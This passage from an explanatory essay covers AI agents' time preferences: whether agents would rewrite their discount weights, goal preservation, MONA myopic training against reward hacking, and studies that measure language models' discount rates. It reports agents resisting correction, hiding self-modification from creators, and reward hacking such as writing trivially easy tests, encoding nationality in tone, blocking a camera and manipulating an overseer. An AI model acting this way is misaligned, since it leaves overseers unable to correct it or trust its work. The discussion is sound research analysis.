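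The same kind of rewrite would protect Dougherty's patient from the pain pump. If on Monday she fixed the weight she gives to each day's pain, she would still count Tuesday's pain in full on Wednesday and would refuse the second pill.

But nothing makes Monday the right day for the woman to choose. If she waited until Tuesday to rewrite her weights, she would make the preference for taking the 16 permanent. She would also become steadily more patient, like the person in Ahmed's example, only because more time had passed since the change.

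### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent can't find it acceptable for its later self to make choices it now objects to, because its utility function already describes everything it wants. They overlook that an agent might also want to leave later decisions to its later self, a preference their formula has no term for. They do allow that modification might conflict with an agent's other goals, or that the agent might dislike being modified. They compare it to someone who is attracted to very charitable people but dislikes how such people neglect their families. She might not want to remove the dislike, because she would no longer mind neglect by someone she loves.

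The agent may also be unable to change its goals, perhaps because its designers thought they were already right and locked them. Or it may have other ways to control its later self, such as leaving that self with less information and intelligence, so that following the old plan would seem safer than making a new one. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this is dangerous, because the plan can't cover every situation and a less intelligent later self may decide badly.

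Other reasons would only delay the change. An agent that planned to turn against its creators might hide its ability to modify itself until they could no longer stop it. An agent racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe might postpone the change because, even if it took only a few nanoseconds, some resources would move out of reach forever in that time.

Their last reason comes from relativity. The new weights depend on elapsed time, which can differ between two clocks. Suppose an agent makes the change and sends a copy of itself on a very fast journey. When the copy returns, ten years have passed at home but only two on the ship. Delaying an immediate reward by a year would then reduce its value by a twelfth for the agent at home and by a quarter for the traveller, so they could disagree about what to do next. They could avoid this by agreeing to date everything by the clock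 at home, which would also stop an agent from changing its own weights by flying close to a black hole.

### Would an unplanned goal be inconsistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy claim that if an agent's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will "almost certainly be time-inconsistent", since most ways of discounting the future are. A simple argument supports this. Suppose the agent gives rewards in three successive periods the weights 1, a and b, and reapplies the same weights each period. Its discounting is exponential, and so time-consistent, only if b is exactly a². Values of a and b picked at random from a continuous range would have almost no chance of meeting this condition.

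The argument assumes that the agent applies its weights afresh each time it chooses. If the weights are attached to fixed dates instead, every choice of a and b is consistent. An unplanned goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible before 2040, might also involve no discounting. So it matters whether the goal is likely to be centered, and we can't learn that by counting discount functions. Training also doesn't select goals at random. Designers often train agents on exponentially discounted rewards, although an agent may learn something other than what they intended.

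Inconsistency can also be too small to matter. An agent with almost exponential weights, like those in Callender's example, will change its plans only when two options are nearly equal. Choices about money are also less prone to inconsistency because, as Miller and Yampolskiy note, an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed rate will discount money exponentially. At 5% interest, it should prefer $110 next year to $100 now, however impatient it is, because it can borrow $104 today and repay the loan from the $110.

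Their claim is more plausible for an agent that takes its goals from people, partly because people are sometimes inconsistent. Averaging the preferences of consistent people can also produce inconsistency. Suppose an assistant gives equal weight to two users who both discount exponentially, one multiplying the value of a reward by 0.5 for each year of delay and the other by 0.8. The average of their weights has the formula Ahmed used for fading memories and character traits, which isn't exponential. If the assistant recalculates the average from each new present, its plans can be inconsistent. The next section describes experiments on how today's language models choose between rewards.

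### What counts as preserving a goal?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known argument that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If someone gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now wants, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

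Omohundro also expected such systems to remove any preferences that others could exploit. This seems to conflict with goal preservation when an agent discounts hyperbolically, because its discount function is part of its goal and also makes it exploitable. The conflict disappears once we distinguish the discount formula from the ranking it produces now. If the woman keeps her formula, her ranking of the two rewards will change on Tuesday, so she has to change the formula to keep the ranking. Omohundro's reason for protecting a goal is that later versions of the agent will then bring about what it wants now, which favours keeping the ranking.

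He did allow some exceptions. One, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent might make itself want revenge even when that leaves it worse off, and make this known to deter attackers. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this idea to a time-inconsistent agent, which can regard its later selves as other agents and improve their behaviour by changing its own preferences.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems about three kinds of agent. Its example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function.

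- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It can do no better than to install a function that gives every situation the highest score, after which it has no reason to play chess well.
- An *ignorant* agent doesn't take into account that modifying itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent to such modifications, and may make a disastrous one by accident.
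- A *realistic* agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. It leaves the function alone, because a version of itself that didn't care about winning would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, but they assumed exponential discounting. The conclusion fails with hyperbolic weights. On Monday, the woman can foresee her choice on Tuesday, and she would rewrite herself because she judges that choice by Monday's weights. The agents that Everitt and colleagues describe also resist correction by their designers. That would be a problem under hyperbolic discounting too, since an agent that froze its weights on an unfortunate day would want to keep them.

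The same difficulty arises for preferences that depend on *who* one is. In the forum post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai imagines a selfish agent that is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the two units, because both copies will be its future selves. Afterwards, a selfish copy will take the one unit for itself. So the agent has a reason to stop being selfish in this way before it is copied.

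Dai suggests that an AI in this position would freeze its current values. A person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let her values change with her observations, and rewind them to what they were before. If she went back to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish, because at that point she didn't know which person she was. The time-biased agent seems to have the same two options. It could freeze its weights, which would preserve Monday's impatience, or rewind them to before it knew what day it was, which might leave it with no day to favour and so bring it closer to temporal neutrality. Omohundro's argument would not lead it to rewind, because freezing is better by Monday's weights.

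An agent can still have a reason to modify itself after its discount function is corrected. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, mentions a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In one version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 after tails. Before the toss, agreeing to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying just loses $100, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to bind itself before the toss, however it discounts. Unlike the hyperbolic discounter, it changes its mind because it has learned how the coin landed.

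### Why past reward usually doesn't matter

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high numerical rewards. In the standard setup, it tries to maximise the sum of its current and future rewards. It may use past rewards to predict what will happen next, but they add nothing to the value of an action, so the agent has what would be called absolute future bias in a person.

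Suppose we gave past rewards some weight p anyway:

value of an action = p × (past reward) + (expected future reward, given the action)

If the agent has already collected a reward of 40 and must choose between an action that will bring 3 more and one that will bring 5 more, it prefers the second whether p, the weight it gives past reward, is 0 or 1. The past reward is the same for both actions, so it cancels out. Lattimore and Hutter count only reward from the present step onward when they define value, and note that the weights an agent gives to earlier steps therefore do not matter.

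Past events can still matter. In one example, an agent chooses between pizza and pasta every evening. It prefers pizza but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row, so it needs to know what it ate yesterday, but not how much it enjoyed the meal.

A standard reinforcement learner ranks situations as Parfit's patient does. If a penalty of 10 is behind it and nothing bad is ahead, it values its situation at 0. If it avoided that penalty but has a penalty of 1 ahead, the value is −1. This ranking does no harm, because the learner never gets to choose between the two pasts.

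The cases in which future bias hurt people drop one of the assumptions behind the cancellation:

- Tim's past shocks aren't fixed independently of his choice. He affects them through the time machine or, in the other version, his choice is evidence of how many there were.
- Dougherty's patient doesn't simply add up her pains. She is uncertain about Tuesday, but that alone would be harmless, since her expected past pain is the same whichever pill she takes. It matters because she also cares about the gap between her possible totals.
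- Victoria uses the value of past experiences to decide how much she still owes. A standard learner with no reward for paying would leave the restaurant nothing, but it would also have planned to leave nothing before the meal.

An artificial agent that counts only future rewards can fail at a goal that depends on past ones. Suppose its designers want it to finish a game with at least 10 points. It has 9, and can either take 1 more for certain or accept a 50% chance of 3 more and otherwise get none. If it maximizes expected future points, it will gamble, because the gamble is worth 1.5 points on average, and it will miss the target half the time. The usual remedy is to let it see its score and reward it only for reaching the target. It then doesn't need to remember past rewards, because the target applies to its total score, which includes the points it has already earned.

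### Short horizons on purpose

Planning over many steps can also let an agent find elaborate ways to get a high reward without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed preventing some of this by training agents to care only about the current step, a method they called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

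An ordinary learner chooses an action by adding its immediate reward to the rewards expected later. A MONA agent adds something different:

value of an action = immediate reward + an overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another AI system, judges how useful the action seems for what comes next. The agent gains nothing by setting up a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand, because rewards from later steps don't count in training.

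Researchers at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

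The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera. Agents with long enough horizons did this, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the overseer's judgments were less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

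An agent with a horizon of one step also avoids the two-step agent's problem with the growing reward. The two-step agent kept moving on because it cared about the next step, whereas an agent that cares only about the current step would take the 1/2 immediately. It never abandons a plan, because it has no preferences about later steps. For the same reason, it lacks the motive to protect its goals that Omohundro describes, unless the overseer approves of its doing so.

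The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer judging it in advance would probably have disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

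MONA also leaves some reward hacking in place. An agent can still flatter a user in a single reply, or write code that checks for the expected tests and returns the right answers. It may also try to mislead the overseer into approving. The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of the decision-making model responded to each loan summary, the model learned to influence that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

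Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. Language models trained to predict only the next word still write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes one incentive to scheme over many steps, but a model could have acquired long-term aims another way.

### Learning what an inconsistent person wants

Time bias causes a different problem when an artificial agent learns its goals by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's choices and looks for rewards that would explain them. Most such programs assume that the person discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate asked what these programs could learn from someone who discounts in another way.

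Suppose an assistant sees that a woman usually skips the gym. She gives tomorrow's benefits half the weight of today's, and the assistant knows this. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Effort today | Benefit tomorrow | Value to her now | Value if tomorrow counts for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise is hard but does her good | −6 | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| Exercise is a nuisance and does nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

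In Skalse and Abate's model, people don't always choose the best option, but how often they choose each one depends only on its value to them. Both explanations give exercise a value of −1, so they predict the same behaviour, and watching her make this choice, however many times, would not show which is true. An assistant designed to plan for her more patiently would need to know, because exercise would be the better choice under one explanation but not the other.

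Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is very general. In nearly all situations that end after a limited number of steps, whatever the person's true rewards, some other set of rewards would produce the same behaviour but call for different choices under another discount function. This holds as long as the two functions give the next step different weights. If they give it the same weight but differ on later steps, the problem still arises in at least one situation.

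Someone who discounted exponentially at a half would create the same ambiguity at the gym, but the assistant could deal with it by using her rate in its own plans. No exponential rate would work for a hyperbolic discounter, because none matches her weights at every delay. Watching her in other situations or asking her might help. Skalse and Abate conclude only that observing behaviour may not be enough on its own.

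The assistant could adopt her hyperbolic weights instead, but it would have to decide when to apply them. On Monday, the woman with the two rewards would ask it to make sure she waits for the 30, but on Tuesday she would ask it for the 16. A resolute assistant would refuse Tuesday's request and a naive one would grant it, and nobody could tell from a complete record of her choices which of them was helping her.

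## Time preferences measured in language models

An assistant that makes choices for someone has to weigh sooner outcomes against later ones, even if nobody has told it how. Researchers mostly measure how language models do this with a test economists use on people, a series of choices between money now and more money later.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers repeat the question and look for the amount at which the model chooses the later payment half the time. Suppose a model chooses equally often between $100 now and $105 in a year. A payment in a year then has a weight of 100/105, or about 0.95. If the model discounts exponentially, its rate is 5% a year, and $100 now should be equivalent to about $128 in five years. If it discounts hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) after t years, k is 0.05 and the equivalent amount should be $125. Researchers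 can ask about several delays to see which curve fits better, but the two curves differ little when a model discounts as little as this one.

### The shape of the curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fit the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and an exponential curve fit them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit got worse. For this trend, the researchers excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

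Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape of larger models' discount curves that these models place considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting can still give the future little weight. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 1 per year gives a reward in ten years a weight of 0.09, while an exponential discounter at 5% per year gives it 0.61.

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, used a finer set of choices. They asked 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after a month, six months, a year or five years. They tested each model on 240 later payments, 20 times each, reversing the order of the options half the time. Each model's score was the single annual interest rate that best matched its answers, under the rule that it should wait whenever the later payment beat that rate.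 Scores ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With hyperbolic discounting, the rate would fall as the delay grew. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
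| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Nine of the 16 models had their highest discount rate at one month, as hyperbolic discounting would predict. But 12 had a higher rate at five years than at one year, which hyperbolic discounting would not predict. Among these five models, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate that fell with each longer delay.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the high rates at one month could come from a fixed cost of switching to the later payment. If a model treats waiting as a $1 inconvenience regardless of the delay, that adds about 12 percentage points to its annual rate over a month but only one over a year. In one trial, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its explanation mentioned that the payer might default, the user might forget to claim the money, and keeping track of it would be a burden. Someone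 with no pure time preference could give the same reasons.

### Answers that no discount rate describes

Some models' answers make little sense as discounting of any kind. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested openly available models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with payments of up to $85 and delays of up to six months. They estimated how much extra money it took for a model to choose the later payment. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, this amount fell as the delay grew, as if a person wanted an extra $5 to wait a week but only an extra $3 to wait six months.

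Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, whose answers required more money for longer delays. Even its amounts changed when the researchers switched off its ability to reason before answering. Researchers can still fit a discount rate to irregular answers like these, but the rate won't predict the model's next choices.

A model can also give consistent answers without using the dates to plan. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models a choice between an investment paying $20,000 in six months and one paying between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years, which only the first investment could meet.

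With no deadline, a version of Qwen3-4B made the same choice whichever option came first. With a deadline, about half the time it picked the investment that couldn't pay out in time, mostly because of the order of the options. A few commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, chose sensibly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

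### Making a model more patient

Instructions would make little difference to a model with fixed time preferences. To measure the difference they make, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and then gave them a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The model had to reply with the number of the first question on which it would choose to wait. The researchers used this number to calculate a discount factor, which could differ between the two instructions by at most 0.33.

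Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to the maximum. They also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o's answers were scattered and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

This failure to adjust may have had more to do with the task than with how GPT-4o handles time. Fish and colleagues tested the same version, and when the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted, it chose correctly 98% of the time, even though the amounts were close to the point of indifference. "Future-oriented" is much vaguer than an interest rate, and picking a question number from a list is an odd way to make a choice.

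In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed a model's answers without changing the prompt. A language model passes text through layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. In the version of Qwen3-4B they had tested with deadlines, they found a direction in these numbers that separated short-term answers from long-term ones. They then shifted the activations in that direction while the model ran.

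The most effective setting made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high. Pushing the other way made short-term answers more likely. When the model wrote freely, its advice shifted between dealing with immediate emergencies and planning strategically, and stronger pushes made its writing worse. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. They measured the odds of one kind of answer rather than a discount rate, so they may have changed how much the model talks about the long term without changing how much later money it would accept in place of money now.

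### More or less patient than people?

In an early study, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed a basic test of competence. Four of the others sometimes preferred $0 now to some money later. The three that passed discounted delayed money more steeply than people do, although a hyperbolic curve fit Gemini's answers much less well than the other two models' answers.

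Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the opposite with a standard 27-choice questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues had used with people. Every model they tested had a k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. Kirby's questionnaire counts delays in days, so we can use these figures to calculate what payment in six months would be worth as much as $100 now. The last two rows use the six-month rates from *EconEvals*.

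| Who is choosing | Measured rate | Payment in six months worth $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| People in Kirby's comparison group | k = 0.013 | $334 |
| Qwen3-4B | k = 0.0025 | $145 |
| A Claude model and a Gemini model | k = 0.0016 | $129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% a year | $106 |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% a year | $103 |

Recent models appear patient on both the questionnaire and *EconEvals*, but the questionnaire implies that a Claude model requires an extra $29 to wait six months, while *EconEvals* implies that an older Claude model requires an extra $6. Differences between the models may explain part of this gap. But the questionnaire has only 27 questions, so it can't measure rates very finely, which may be why Qwen3-8B and the Claude model both scored exactly 0.0016. The choice of test could easily affect the measured rate as much as the choice of model does.

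The size of the sums probably also helps to explain why the 2024 and 2026 studies disagree about how models compare with people. Ross and colleagues compared their models with people in a 1991 experiment about sums of up to $1,000, whereas Kirby's questionnaire offers less than $100. Mazyaki and colleagues note that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The people in the 2024 comparison were therefore probably more patient, so the same model could look impatient beside them and patient beside Kirby's participants. The longest delays were also very different, at about six months in Kirby's questionnaire and 50 years in the 2024 study.

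Newer models may really be more patient as well, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. In *EconEvals*, Gemini's rate fell from 7.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rose to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. More capable models tended to answer more consistently, so their rates are more meaningful.

The effect of wording is harder to assess. Fish and colleagues added 36 user names to their prompt and found no significant effect on six models, but a name is a very small change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a bigger difference when they let models reason first, which made Qwen3-4B more impatient and Qwen3-8B more patient. To measure how much each factor matters, researchers would need to ask old and new models the same questions, with the same sums and delays, and compare their answers with those of the same group of people. The newest models in these studies came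 out before June 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

### Whose preference is it?

A model choosing between payments for a user has a good reason to discount later ones, whatever its own preferences, because the user could invest the earlier payment. Fourteen of the 16 discount rates in *EconEvals* were between 3.8% and 7.5%, roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned some personal finance. Such a rate is useful to know before letting the model handle someone's money, but it doesn't show whether the model cares more about the near future.

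Asking the model to choose for itself, as Ross and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. The model never receives the $1,000 and has nothing to spend it on. It has also learned from human writing that includes people's financial decisions and probably reports of these experiments, so a hyperbolic curve could come from imitating people who discount hyperbolically. The 2024 study changed the wording of the original human experiments for this reason, but acknowledges that the models may still have been repeating memorised answers.

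Models can also imitate particular kinds of people. When Qwen3-4B answered as a heroin user, its discount rate k rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041. Heroin users do discount steeply, but 0.0041 is still far below the figure for ordinary people. The model may also be playing a character under the ordinary prompt, that of a sensible and helpful assistant. Mazyaki and colleagues found that the two models that followed instructions best were future-oriented when told to act as an AI, and concluded that these models had internalised this outlook. The models could equally have been imitating the way people usually describe an AI.

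Choices with real consequences for a model's own work would be better evidence. For example, researchers could let an agent choose between finishing a small part of its task now and a larger part later, then carry out its choice. If the agent made similar trade-offs across different tasks, without being told whose interests to serve, imitation would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could also move the date forward and offer the choice again, because choices made on a single day can't show whether a model, or a person, would later abandon a plan.

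These experiments only involve future payments, so they don't show whether models are biased toward the future over the past. Researchers could ask a model which of Parfit's two operations it would prefer, but the answer would be even harder to interpret than a choice about money, because the model undergoes neither operation and its training data probably includes Parfit's own answer.
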